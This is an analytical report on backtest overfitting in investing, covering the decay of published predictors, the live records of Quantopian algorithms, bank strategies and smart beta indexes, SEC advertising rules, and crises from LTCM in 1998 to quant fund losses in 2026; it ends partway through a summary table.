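The cause of decay matters in practice. Overfitting affects both investors with secret strategies and those who use published research, but Falck and colleagues point out that competition is a much smaller concern for investors with secret strategies.

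The evidence conflicts on whether predictors' returns fell because of publication or because the whole market changed. When Chen and colleagues ran a regression that allowed for a general drop in returns after 2004, the decline after the end of the original samples vanished for predictors without a risk explanation, although the margin of error was wide. This suggests that a market-wide change, such as cheaper and faster electronic trading, caused most of the decline. But McLean and Pontiff found a large publication effect even when comparing predictors within the same month. The studies cover different predictors and years, and neither result clearly overrules the other.

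Evidence from foreign markets is also ambiguous. Falck and colleagues tested their predictors in eight markets outside the US and adjusted for the smaller number of stocks there. On average, the predictors kept about 40% of their original Sharpe ratio. They may have been overfitted to US data, but international funds may also have competed away some of the returns, or the predictors may depend on American accounting rules. Jensen and colleagues cite a study that found a reliable decline in returns after publication only in the US. Funds may have traded less aggressively elsewhere. Overfitting could produce the same pattern, because searching only US data would not have inflated the earlier foreign returns, so they would have been less likely to fall.

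*Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) adds other possible causes, including changes in volatility, trading costs and the reward for risk. It argues that falling returns alone are not enough to identify crowding. Evidence of what investors held or sold short, like McLean and Pontiff's, is more useful for that.

It is often impossible to tell even how much a single strategy has decayed. The average predictor in McLean and Pontiff's data had a t-statistic of 3.55 over 27 years, which implies a Sharpe ratio of about 0.7. If the true ratio halves after publication, the ratio measured over the next 13 years will usually fall between −0.2 and 0.9, a range that includes both a complete collapse and no decline. Averaging across a hundred or more predictors removes much of this noise, so the studies can show that a typical published predictor lost about half its return, but not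 why a particular one failed.

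## How launched strategies performed against their backtests

The academic predictors in the previous section lost about half their returns after publication. Investors are more likely to see a backtest in a sales brochure. Banks and fund companies choose what to launch partly by what will sell, and they can test as many versions as they like beforehand. Several studies have compared the backtests of launched strategies with their later results, and most found a larger shortfall than for the academic predictors.

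### 888 algorithms on Quantopian

Quantopian was a website where anyone could write a trading algorithm and backtest it on US share prices. In *All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (2016), Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues tested 888 of these algorithms on at least six months of prices from after users had deployed them. The original backtests ran from 2010 until deployment in the first half of 2015. The later results were also simulated, but users could no longer change the code.

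The backtested Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later Sharpe ratios. Backtested average returns were an even worse predictor. According to LeCompte's summary, *In-sample vs. Out-of-sample Performance of 888 Trading Strategies*, algorithms with higher backtested returns tended to have slightly lower returns afterwards.

The later period was too short for any score to predict it well, so this result doesn't prove that the backtests were worthless. A Sharpe ratio measured over eight months has a standard error of about 1.2. If the algorithms' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, they would explain only about 14% of the variation in the measured ones, and a five-year backtest without overfitting would explain 8%. If the standard deviation were 0.3, that backtest would explain just under 2%, about what Wiecki and colleagues found.

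The stronger evidence of overfitting comes from Quantopian's logs, which recorded how much each strategy's author had backtested. In most finance studies, researchers can only guess at the number of trials. The more backtesting an author had done, the further the strategy's later results fell short of its backtest. Authors who backtested more may have differed in other ways, such as starting from weaker ideas that needed more adjustment, so the relationship doesn't isolate the effect of repeated backtesting.

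Risk was much easier to predict than return. Backtested volatility explained 67% of the variation in later volatility, and the backtested maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a peak) explained 34%. Whether an algorithm hedged its purchases with short sales also helped predict its results. Volatility is predictable partly because it takes little data to measure. Eight months of daily returns are enough to estimate it to within about 5% if it stays constant, but they provide almost no information about a typical strategy's average return.

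Wiecki and colleagues also trained machine learning models on many backtest features at once. On algorithms held back from training, the best model explained 17% of the variation in later Sharpe ratios. A portfolio of the ten algorithms it ranked highest had a later Sharpe ratio of 1.8, compared with 0.7 for the ten with the highest backtested ratios. LeCompte warns that trying several models on the same data is another form of selection. The model may also have learned which styles happened to suit those eight months.

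### Strategies sold by investment banks

Many of Quantopian's users were amateurs, but professionals' backtests were also unreliable. Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez (2017) studied "alternative beta" strategies, which investment banks sell to large investors. The strategies follow fixed rules meant to profit from known patterns, such as momentum, in shares, bonds, currencies and commodities. The researchers started with a database of about 3,000 strategies and selected 215 with enough data. The average backtest covered 10.7 years and the average live record 4.6 years.

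LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* reports that 215 strategies had a median Sharpe ratio of 1.20 in backtests and 0.31 live. The median strategy's ratio fell by 73%. Only 18 strategies matched or beat their backtests, and 65 earned less than safe government debt. Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2018) attributes the decline to lower returns rather than higher volatility, which fits the Quantopian results.

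Over 4.6 years the standard error is 0.47, so about a quarter of the strategies would have shown a negative ratio even if every one had a true ratio of 0.31. The 65 negative ratios therefore don't mean that 65 strategies were worthless. The stronger evidence against the backtests is that only 18 strategies matched them, when about half, or 107, should have done so if the backtests had been unbiased.

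The most complex strategies, with many rules, filters and parameters, lost over 30 percentage points more of their backtested Sharpe ratio after launch than the simplest ones. Each extra setting multiplies the number of versions a bank can try. The larger loss supports Falck and colleagues' weaker evidence that complex academic predictors decay more.

Some strategies also lost their intended exposures after launch. In backtests, the returns of strategies that bought cheap shares moved with the standard value factor, which measures how cheap shares perform relative to expensive ones. Alpha Architect reports that this relationship disappeared in live use. Strategies based on share volatility or currency interest rates kept their intended exposures.

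Luck alone could produce a gap this large if a bank tested enough versions of a strategy. If every version had a true Sharpe ratio of 0.31, the bank would need to pick the best of about 300 independent versions to reach 1.20 on 10.7 years of data. If the versions' returns had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, it would need about 30,000. An automated search could easily test that many, but a small team adjusting a strategy by hand could not.

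*How should you discount your backtest PnL?* models strategies that researchers adjust by hand. A research team shows a strategy to its investment committee only if the backtested Sharpe ratio exceeds a threshold, such as 0.7. If the strategy falls short, the team keeps adjusting it until it passes, and the model assumes that these adjustments make it slightly worse. For true Sharpe ratios of 0.3 to 0.5, the backtest then overstates the later ratio about twofold, in line with the industry's habit of halving backtested ratios. More years of data don't remove the overstatement, because the team stops only when the strategy passes. The median ratio of the bank strategies fell almost fourfold, so the banks either searched harder than the team in the model or had other problems as well.

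In a follow-up, Suhonen and Lennkh (2019) examined the live records of 349 bank strategies from 2008 to 2017. The banks discontinued about 22% of them during that time, and dropped the most complex strategies at twice the rate of simpler ones. LeCompte reports in *Alternative Beta Live* that public data that omit discontinued strategies overstate returns by up to 37% for strategies that trade only shares.

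The follow-up also found that a portfolio spread across all the strategies had a Sharpe ratio of 0.88 before some fees were deducted, compared with 0.31 for the median strategy. The portfolio did better because the strategies' gains and losses partly offset each other. But exposure to ordinary shares and bonds explained about two-thirds of its performance. The missing fees were 0.75% to 1% a year in the early years, about as much as the portfolio's average return of 0.80%.

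### Funds built on backtested indexes

An index fund holds the shares in a published index, such as the S&P 500. Many newer indexes don't have a long published record. A provider invents a rule for choosing and weighting shares, calculates what the rule would have earned in the past, and licenses the index to a fund company. The resulting product is usually an exchange-traded fund (ETF), which investors can buy and sell like a share.

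Vanguard studied 370 indexes in 2012. ThinkAdvisor's *ETF Buyers Beware of Back-Filled Indexes* (2012) reports that more than half of the indexes that ETFs tracked were less than six months old when the fund launched. On average, the indexes beat the US stock market by 10.31% a year in five years of backtested data, then trailed it by 0.93% a year in the five years after they went live. PLANADVISER's *Vanguard Principal Advises Against "Rearview Mirror Investing"* reports that the share of indexes that beat the market fell from 87% in the backtests to 51% after they went live.

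Other studies found smaller advantages in the backtests, but again most or all of the advantage disappeared. ETF Stream's *Index outperformance ends when funds launch* describes research by Morningstar, which rates funds. *Live from Newport Beach. It's Smart Beta!* (Li and West, 2017) examined "smart beta" indexes, which weight shares by something other than market value, such as dividends or recent returns. Li and West's employer, Research Affiliates, designs such indexes. The most thorough study, *The Smart Beta Mirage* (Huang, Song and Xiang, 2024), covered 238 US funds listed between 2000 and 2018.

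| Study | Indexes | Yearly advantage before | Yearly advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard | 370 | 10.31% | −0.93% |
| Morningstar | – | 1.4% | 0.39% |
| Li and West | 125 | 2.8% | 0.5% |
| Huang and colleagues | 223 | 2.77% | −0.44% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Huang and colleagues adjust for market exposure by measuring alpha, and they split the record at the date the fund became available. Vanguard, like Li and West, splits it at the date the index went live. The average index had been live for three years when its fund was listed, though the median was five months. Huang and colleagues found an even sharper decline when they split at the index's release date instead.

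In Li and West's extreme cases, backtests were a poor guide to performance in the near future. The five indexes with the best backtests beat the S&P 500 by an average of 1.5% in their first live year, while the five with the worst backtests beat it by 6.4%. Three of the five with the worst backtests belonged to one family and launched in the same month, so this anecdote illustrates luck and is no reason to favor indexes with bad backtests.

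### Evidence that providers fitted indexes to the past

If overfitting caused the decline, the decline should be largest for indexes whose designers had the most freedom. Huang and colleagues tested this by comparing groups of indexes.

| Type of index | Alpha before the fund's listing | Alpha after |
|---|---|---|
| Combines several factors | 4.11% | −0.79% |
| Value or growth only | 1.16% | −0.60% |
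| Fund company had more influence on the design | 3.64% | −0.62% |
| Fund company had less influence | 1.51% | −0.18% |
| One fund tracks the index | 3.04% | −0.46% |
| Several funds track the index | 0.48% | −0.30% |

The backtested alphas range from 0.48% to 4.11%, but the alphas after launch are all slightly below zero. More freedom in designing an index therefore improved its backtest but not its later performance. This is hard to explain without overfitting, because neither a weaker market nor higher costs would have improved the backtests of multi-factor indexes or those shaped by a fund company.

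Fund companies had good reason to want impressive backtests. A one-standard-deviation increase in an index's backtested alpha was associated with 6 percentage points more new money per month in the fund's first year, when the median inflow was 11% a month. Huang and colleagues accept that index designers may have believed in their own backtests. Believing in a backtest does not reduce the overfitting that comes from keeping whichever version scores best.

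### Other explanations for the decline

A whole style of investing may become less profitable as more people adopt it or when markets weaken. To account for this, Huang and colleagues compared each index with the oldest index of the same style. For example, they compared value indexes with the Russell 1000 Value Index. The newer indexes beat the older ones by 2.74% a year in backtests and trailed them by 0.93% a year afterwards. A decline in the whole style would have affected both, so it can't explain this reversal. The publication of academic research can't explain it either, because the decline was almost as large when they used only data from after the relevant paper had appeared.

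Another of their arguments is weaker. They contrast the indexes' drop of more than 3 percentage points with earlier evidence that factor returns declined by only about 0.3 points a year. But the midpoints of the "before" and "after" periods are about nine and a half years apart, and a decline of 0.3 points a year over that time would total almost 3 points.

A company that launches a fund after its index has had a lucky run will often see worse results next, even if it tested only one index. The evidence conflicts on whether launches tend to follow such runs. Li and West found that outperformance was extremely strong in the three years before launch and peaked about six months before it. Huang and colleagues found a lower alpha in the last three years before listing (1.51%) than over the whole backtest (2.77%), which suggests that the advantage did not come from a late run of luck.

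The median fall in the bank strategies' Sharpe ratios was 62% when only the three years before and after launch were counted, compared with 73% over the full records, according to Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017). This window can't avoid the crash of 2008–2009 for all the strategies, contrary to the blog post, since 96 of them went live between 2005 and 2009. Still, differences between market periods may explain some of the gap.

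Crowding, or too much money in the same shares, should hurt the largest funds most, but Huang and colleagues found larger declines in the indexes behind small funds. This comparison is unreliable because they measured fund size after launch, and funds that do badly tend to stay small. They also found no significant relationship between the decline and the number of shares an index held or how easily those shares trade. These measures depend less on how well a fund did.

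Li and West name trading costs, along with overfitting, as a main reason for the gap. But ordinary trading costs can't explain the results in the table above, because an index is a calculation and has none. Investors in the actual funds did worse than the indexes, with an average alpha of −0.59% before fees and −0.87% after. Large funds can still affect an index indirectly by all buying a share just before it joins, which pushes up the price. Li and West expect this cost to grow.

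Three studies found that the advantage took time to fade, whereas pure overfitting should make it disappear at once. In Huang and colleagues' data, the average alpha was 0.69% in the first year after listing and 0.15% over the first three years. Li and West's indexes beat the market by 1.4% in their first live year but by only 0.1% a year over three. McLean and Pontiff saw a similar delay with academic predictors. Money flowing into new funds may briefly support the prices of the shares they hold, although the margins of error are wide enough that the delay could be chance.

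Overfitting seems the best explanation for most of the decline in smart beta indexes' performance after launch. The evidence is less complete for the bank strategies, because nobody has compared them with older strategies of the same kind in this way.

### When two programs backtest the same strategy

Part of the difference between a backtest and live results can come from the software. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* ran 15 strategies through five backtesting programs, using the same prices for 180 large US companies from 2020 to 2024. The programs differed only in how they carried out the simulation.

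With no trading costs, all five programs gave identical results. With costs of up to 0.6% per trade, the total returns they calculated differed by less than 0.75 percentage points for 12 of the 15 strategies. The largest difference, 3.71 points, came from strategies that traded very often. No strategy had a positive Sharpe ratio in one program and a negative one in another. These software differences are far too small to explain the decline in the bank strategies.

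Bugs could distort results more. While checking programs for the study, the researchers found seven undocumented defects. In Backtrader, a popular free program, a default setting divides the commission a user enters by 100. The first section described a strategy whose Sharpe ratio falls from 0.75 to 0.55 when each of its twenty yearly trades costs 0.1%. A user who entered that cost and triggered this defect would see a ratio of almost 0.75. Running a strategy in a second program is an easy way to catch such errors, but both programs will give the same wrong answer if they are built on the same unrealistic assumption.

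### How long a live record must be

A live record avoids the selection that inflates backtests, but it is usually short. The minimum track record length is the number of returns an investor needs before a measured Sharpe ratio is convincingly above some benchmark. It follows from solving the formula inside the deflated Sharpe ratio for *T*:

*T* = 1 + (1 − γ₃ × SR + (γ₄ − 1)/4 × SR²) × (*z* / (SR − SR\*))².

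As before, SR is the measured ratio per period, and γ₃ and γ₄ are the skewness and kurtosis of the returns. SR\* is the benchmark ratio, and *z* is the number of standard errors that the desired confidence requires. If returns are normal and the ratio per period is small, the first bracket is close to 1, and the formula reduces to

years needed ≈ (*z* / (annual SR − annual SR\*))².

If a strategy has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and the benchmark is zero, an investor needs (3.29/0.5)² = 43 years of returns for 99.9% confidence in a two-sided test, where *z* is 3.29. *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* gives this figure. A one-sided test would take 38 years.

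| Measured Sharpe ratio | Years for 95% confidence | Years for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 43 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 43 |
| 1.0 | 3.8 | 11 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.7 |

Even these lengths are optimistic for planning. A strategy with a true ratio of 0.5 will have a measured ratio below 0.5 about half the time, so after 15 years it has only an even chance of passing the 95% test. An 80% chance takes 31 years, and few strategies, managers or markets stay the same for that long.

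An investor can learn that a strategy is worse than its backtest long before learning whether it is any good. The median bank strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.20 in its backtest and 0.31 live. About five years of live results at 0.31 are enough to reject a true ratio of 1.20 with 95% confidence, but it takes about 40 years of such results to show that the true ratio is above zero.

Choosing the best strategy by its live record creates the same selection problem as choosing it by its backtest. If all 215 bank strategies had been independent and had true Sharpe ratios of zero, the best would still have had an expected live Sharpe ratio of about 1.3 over 4.6 years.

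### The rule on advertising backtests

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) treats backtests as hypothetical performance, along with targets and projections. Under its Marketing Rule, adopted in December 2020, an adviser may advertise such figures only if it has policies designed to ensure that they are relevant to the intended audience's financial situation and goals. The adviser must also explain the criteria and assumptions behind the calculation and give the audience enough information to understand the risks and limitations.

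The SEC's marketing rule has exceptions. For example, InvestmentNews' *SEC marketing rule & online reviews* notes that hypothetical performance sent in reply to an investor's unsolicited request doesn't count as an advertisement. The rule also doesn't explicitly require advisers to say how many strategies they tried, which a reader would need to know to correct the result. And it applies to advisers, whereas Huang and colleagues found that index providers promote backtests on their own websites and through data companies.

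The SEC brought its first case under the Marketing Rule in August 2023, according to a timeline from the CFA Institute (2026), a professional body for investment analysts. Private Equity Law Report's *Navigating Persistent Challenges and Ambiguities of the Marketing Rule* notes that most enforcement actions since then have involved hypothetical performance. In one case, described in Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cracks Down on Marketing Rule Violations*, an adviser paid a $430,000 penalty and had to review its policies on advertising hypothetical performance.

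The SEC's Marketing Rule remains in force, although the agency has partly shifted its attention elsewhere. Mintz's *SEC Marketing Rule Enforcement in 2026* (2026) describes a December 2025 warning to advisers that focused on testimonials, endorsements and ratings. In January 2026, SEC staff published new guidance on the fees advisers may assume when calculating net performance (Allensworth, Porter and colleagues, *SEC Staff Issues Two New FAQs on Marketing Rule*, 2026). By July, Nicodemus saw signs that enforcement might increase (*By creating a new AI and exams position …*, 2026).

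Brokers have followed stricter rules set by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees them. In October 2026, Almazora (2026) reported in *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* that the SEC had approved changes that will let brokers show customers targeted returns. A securities lawyer quoted in the article warned that the rules for brokers and advisers will still differ.

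## Crises in which historically tested models failed

Most of the launched products in the previous section disappointed slowly over years. Other models that looked sound on historical data failed within days or weeks and cost their users a large part of their money. The evidence mostly points to causes other than backtest overfitting for these crises.

A tested model can fail for at least four reasons, and most crises involve more than one. Its designers may have fitted it to noise. The historical sample may lack the event that matters most, such as a nationwide fall in house prices. Many investors may hold similar positions, so that one investor's selling causes losses for the rest (crowding). Leverage, or borrowing to hold larger positions, can turn a modest error into a ruinous loss.

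### Long-Term Capital Management, 1998

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated private fund for institutions and wealthy people. Its partners included the bond trader John Meriwether and the economists Robert Merton and Myron Scholes. It looked for similar assets with different prices. For example, newly issued US government bonds usually cost slightly more than almost identical older ones because the new ones are easier to sell. A fund can buy the older bonds, sell the newer ones short and wait for the prices to converge.

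Such price gaps are tiny, so the trades are worthwhile only with leverage. *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, reports that LTCM earned about 40% after fees in both 1995 and 1996, and slightly less than 20% in 1997. The fund then returned $2.7 billion to investors without shrinking its positions. This left $4.8 billion of capital to support more than $125 billion of assets, a leverage ratio of about 26 to 1.

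LTCM relied on diversification to limit its risk. MacKenzie's *Arbitrage* (2006), a sociologist's account based on interviews with the partners and their competitors, reports that five years of data showed correlations of 0.1 or less between the fund's positions. To be cautious, the partners assumed correlations of 0.3. Their risk model predicted annual volatility of 14.5%, and actual volatility was only 11%. They also calculated what they would lose in hypothetical disasters, such as a stock market crash or a default by the Italian government.

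On August 17, 1998, Russia devalued the ruble and defaulted on its domestic debt. Investors around the world rushed into the safest and most easily traded assets, and the price gaps that LTCM had expected to close widened. The fund lost $550 million on August 21 and $1.8 billion, or 44% of its capital, over the month. On September 23, fourteen firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in exchange for 90% of the fund.

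During the crisis, the correlations between LTCM's positions rose to about 0.7. If *n* equally risky positions all have the same correlation ρ with one another, then

portfolio volatility = volatility of one position × √((1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*).

For LTCM's 13 major positions, the square root is 0.41 at a correlation of 0.1, 0.59 at 0.3 and 0.85 at 0.7. The rise from the assumed 0.3 to 0.7 made the portfolio about 43% more volatile, far too little to explain the loss. Annual volatility of 14.5% is about 4.2% a month, so a 44% loss is more than ten standard deviations, and still more than seven at a correlation of 0.7. The individual price gaps must also have moved much further than the model allowed. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets agrees that losses in individual markets greatly exceeded what models estimated in calmer periods had suggested. Five years of data was too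 short a sample to include a crisis like this one.

Jorion (1999), in *Risk Management Lessons from Long-Term Capital Management*, describes something closer to overfitting. LTCM used the same table of historical volatilities and correlations both to choose its positions and to measure their risk. Choosing positions because they look safe tends to select those whose risk the table understates, so the table will also understate the risk of the whole portfolio. Choosing the best backtest similarly tends to select a lucky one. Jorion adds that LTCM's method favors bets, such as selling options, that pay off steadily in recent history but lose heavily in extreme events.

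MacKenzie argues that crowding made the crisis much worse. LTCM's success had encouraged banks and other hedge funds to copy its trades. In July 1998, the parent company of Salomon Brothers, an investment bank, closed Salomon's US arbitrage desk and quickly sold its positions. The sales caused losses for everyone who held similar positions. After the Russian default, other imitators also had to sell.

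MacKenzie compares similar prices in different countries to separate crowding from the general rush to safety. One of LTCM's main bets concerned the swap spread, the gap between the fixed interest rate in a swap contract between banks and the yield on a government bond. A rush to safety should widen this gap everywhere. If imitators were also closing their trades, it should widen most where LTCM had bet on it narrowing.

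| Country | LTCM's bet | Average gap, June–July 1998 | September 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Narrower | 0.41% | 0.64% |
| UK | Narrower | 0.52% | 0.92% |
| Japan | Neutral | 0.34% | 0.41% |
| France | Wider | 0.17% | 0.23% |

The pattern fits crowding, but it covers only four countries, and the data come from the firm that LTCM's partners founded afterwards. The gap also rose more in France than in Japan relative to its starting level, which doesn't fit. MacKenzie also draws a comparison with September 2001, when investors again rushed to safety, this time after the terrorist attacks. By then far less money was in these trades, and LTCM's successor fund roughly broke even that month. But the fund also had less leverage than LTCM, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of crowding.

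Leverage explains why the fund could not wait for prices to recover. A loss of $1.8 billion was about 1.4% of its $125 billion in assets. MacKenzie points out that LTCM's leverage was close to the average for the five largest US investment banks, and that leverage cannot explain why prices moved so far. But leverage did determine who survived. The original investors ended up with about $400 million, $4.4 billion less than at the start of the year. If LTCM had kept the $2.7 billion it had just paid out, the same losses would have left it with about $3.1 billion.

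### Quantitative equity funds, August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that used computer models to trade shares suffered losses that were practically impossible according to those models. The funds bought some shares and sold others short in equal amounts, so market-wide movements should have had little effect on them. Press reports put their losses for the month so far at 5% to 30%. The chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

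The funds kept their strategies secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple one of the same general type. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. If there are *N* shares, the position in share *i* is

position = −(yesterday's return on *i* − yesterday's average return) / *N*.

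The strategy profits when prices reverse after a large move. Before trading costs, it made money on average in every year from 1995 to 2006. In 2006 it averaged 0.15% a day, with a standard deviation of 0.52%. The table shows its returns in the week of the crisis at two levels of leverage, where leverage is the total of long and short positions per dollar of capital.

| Date | 2 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
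| August 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| August 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| August 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| August 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

At 2-to-1 leverage, the three-day loss was 7.6 standard deviations by the previous year's figures. At 8 to 1, the strategy lost a quarter of its capital. A fund at that leverage that kept its full positions on August 10 would have ended the four days down 7.4%. A fund that halved its positions the evening before would have been down 16%, and one that sold everything would have been down 25%.

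Khandani and Lo chose leverage of 8 to 1 because falling returns had pushed funds to borrow more. The strategy's average daily return fell from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.13% in 2007 as investors put more money into pursuing the same profits. A fund would have needed leverage of almost 9 to 1 to match the 1998 return in 2007. Funds could therefore hide the decline from their investors by borrowing more, which also made them more fragile.

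Khandani and Lo propose that the losses began when one large fund had to sell quickly, perhaps because its lenders demanded cash after losses on mortgages. Its sales lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and its purchases to close short positions raised the prices of shares they had sold short. Those funds lost money and cut their own positions, which moved prices further. When the selling ended, prices partly recovered.

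The evidence for this is indirect but persuasive. Nothing remarkable happened in the main markets for shares, bonds, currencies or commodities on August 7 and 8. The rebound on August 10 suggests that the earlier price changes did not reflect news about the companies. The same strategy showed no sign of stress in August 1998, when much less money followed it. Khandani and Lo still call their hypotheses tentative because they had no access to the funds' trading records.

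Historical testing may have contributed to the crowding. Khandani and Lo note that quantitative funds use the same historical data, so they find the same patterns and often take the same positions. They also imagine a popular strategy that buys shares with odd identification numbers and sells those with even ones. If a large fund had to abandon the strategy quickly, everyone else using it would lose money, no matter how well it normally performed. Large losses in such a week are therefore weak evidence that a strategy was overfitted.

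Khandani and Lo (2011) used more detailed data in a follow-up, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, and found that funds had been reducing their positions since July. They dated one burst of selling to the morning of August 1 and a longer one to August 6, a day before the large losses in the original simulation. They concluded that traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell withdrew from August 8. The paper's abstract reports that a simulated strategy that earns money by providing this service lost heavily that week but was profitable before and after, unlike a strategy fitted to noise, which would have had no profits to return to.

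### Mortgage ratings before 2008

Rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's grade bonds by how likely they are to be repaid. Before 2008 they gave their highest grade, AAA, to thousands of bonds backed by American home loans. A bank would combine thousands of loans into a pool and sell several classes of bonds backed by it. The lowest class took the first losses from defaults, so the highest class lost money only if a very large share of borrowers defaulted.

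The danger to the highest class therefore depends on whether borrowers default together. In a simplified version of the standard model, each borrower's financial condition is

√ρ × national conditions + √(1 − ρ) × personal luck,

where both terms follow bell curves and the borrower defaults if the total falls below a threshold. The correlation ρ measures how much borrowers' fortunes move together. Suppose the top class loses money only if more than 30% of the borrowers in a very large pool default. The table gives the probability of that for two average default rates.

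| Correlation ρ | Average default rate 10% | Average default rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03% | 7% |
| 0.10 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.30 | 6% | 23% |

With a default rate of 10%, raising the correlation between defaults from 0.05 to 0.30 makes a loss about 200 times as likely, although the expected number of defaults stays the same. Doubling the default rate has a similar effect. A small mistake in estimating either number can therefore make a risky bond look very safe.

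The agencies had little relevant history for estimating these numbers. US house prices had not fallen sharply nationwide since the 1930s. In the years with good data, borrowers defaulted mainly because of personal misfortune or a regional slump, so lending across many states looked like good protection. In its 2011 report, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry, described a model that Moody's had introduced for mortgages to reliable borrowers. The model simulated 1,250 economic scenarios, in which house prices rose by an average of about 4% a year, and gave little weight to a sharp national fall. Moody's had no dedicated model for subprime loans, those to riskier borrowers, until late 2006.

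House prices then fell by more than a quarter between 2006 and 2012. The Commission found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. Some of the worst results came from collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which repackaged the riskier classes from many pools into new bonds. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), the statistician Nate Silver writes that Standard & Poor's had given AAA-rated CDOs a 0.12% chance of defaulting within five years, and that about 28% defaulted.

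The missing event is the clearest cause, but not the only one. Lenders had lowered their standards, so the new loans were riskier than those in the historical data. The banks that sold the bonds also paid the agencies to rate them. Because the agencies made their rating software available, a bank could adjust a pool until it just qualified for the grade it wanted. Like LTCM's choice of positions, this favored investments whose risk the model understated. It resembles overfitting, except that the banks were exploiting errors in a model rather than noise in the data. Many banks and funds had also bought AAA bonds with borrowed money, so even losses of a few percent could threaten them.

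### Short-volatility products, February 2018

The VIX is an index of how much investors expect US share prices to fluctuate over the next month, calculated from option prices. Traders can bet on it with futures, contracts whose value depends on the VIX at a later date. In calm markets these futures usually lose value as that date approaches, so betting against them earns a steady profit. From 2010, investors could do this through products that traded like shares. The best known, issued by Credit Suisse, almost tripled in value during 2017.

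VIX futures had existed only since 2004, and the contracts behind the Credit Suisse product had never come close to doubling in a day. On February 5, 2018, the US stock market fell 4% and the VIX rose from about 17 to 37. The Credit Suisse product lost about 96% of its value that day, and the bank then closed it.

*The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (2018), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), notes that the VIX rose far more than its historical relationship with share prices implied. ETF Stream's *BIS examination presents VIX verdict* reports that the bank's analysts attributed the spike largely to the internal workings of the options and futures markets. Maizels (2018), in *Is the tail wagging the dog?*, adds that volatility measures for interest rates and currencies moved much less, and links part of the VIX's rise to trading by volatility-linked products.

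The products had to trade because they promised a fixed multiple of each day's return. Suppose a product has $1 billion of investors' money and a short position of $1 billion in futures. If the futures rise by 20%, the product is worth $0.8 billion, but its short position has grown to $1.2 billion. To restore the balance for the next day, it must buy $0.4 billion of futures. In general, a product with assets *A* that promises *L* times the daily return must buy

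*L* × (*L* − 1) × *A* × *r*

of futures after they return *r*. The result is 2*Ar* both for a product that bets against volatility (*L* = −1) and for one that promises double the gain (*L* = 2). Both kinds therefore had to buy after a rise, and their buying pushed prices up further.

Such purchases had mattered less when the products were small. The number of VIX futures contracts outstanding rose from a daily average of about 180,000 in 2011 to 590,000 in 2017, according to Bank for International Settlements figures quoted on the blog True Economics. Prices from the earlier years could not show how the market would behave once the products dominated it. The products were also much riskier than their simple design suggested. An investor who buys an asset without borrowing loses everything only if its price falls to zero, but an investor who bets against it loses everything once its price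 doubles.

### Quantitative fund losses in 2025 and 2026

Quantitative equity funds lost money again in the summer of 2025, but slowly. Goldman Sachs, which can see many hedge funds' positions because it lends to them, estimated the loss at about 4% between early June and late July. Commentators at the time blamed a rally in speculative shares that many of the quantitative funds had sold short. Crowding is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is much thinner than in the reconstruction of August 2007.

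The losses of October 2026 were more widespread. Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October* reports that an index of market-neutral funds lost 2.48%, its worst October on record, according to preliminary data. The month was among the weakest 10% in the past ten years, though others had been worse. The article attributes the losses of both human stock pickers and quantitative funds to the unwinding of crowded positions in AI companies, a reversal of momentum, and managers cutting risk.

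Goldman Sachs data support an explanation based on shared positions. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds slash leverage at fastest pace since March amid October losses* reports that quantitative funds that buy and short shares lost 3.6% in October 2026, while funds run by human stock pickers lost 3.5%. In August 2007, by contrast, the losses at first fell almost entirely on quantitative funds. If overfitted models had been the main problem in 2026, the stock pickers should have done better.

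The quantitative funds' losses also followed gains earlier in the year. Reuters' *Trend hedge funds saw worst week since 2024 as AI stocks fell* (2026) reported that they were up 18.7% for the year with a week of October left, when they had lost only 1.1% for the month. If the two reports cover the same group of funds, the funds were still up about 16% for the year at the end of October.

Results varied widely between firms. D. E. Shaw's main fund gained 0.7% in October and Quantedge's gained 7.2%, while Value Aligned Research Advisors, a fund focused on AI, lost 33%, according to Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends*. On November 5, the Nasdaq 100 index of mostly technology companies fell 6.4%, its largest one-day drop since March 2020.

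The funds' rules required some of the later selling. A volatility-control fund aims for constant risk, so it typically invests a fraction of its money in stocks equal to its target volatility divided by recent volatility. If recent volatility rises from 10% to 20%, the fund sells half its shares, whatever it expects prices to do. Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility* reports that such funds sold about $400 billion of shares between mid-October and late November. A backtest that assumes the fund's trades don't affect prices would miss how much prices fall when many funds sell at once.

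None of these reports presents evidence of overfitting, but they don't rule it out, since nobody outside the funds has compared the funds' backtests with their results.

### What corrections for multiple testing would have caught

The table below gives a judgment of how well the evidence supports each mechanism.

| Case | Fitting to noise | Decisive event missing from the data | Crowding | Leverage |
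|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTCM, 1998 | Weak | Strong | Moderate | Strong |
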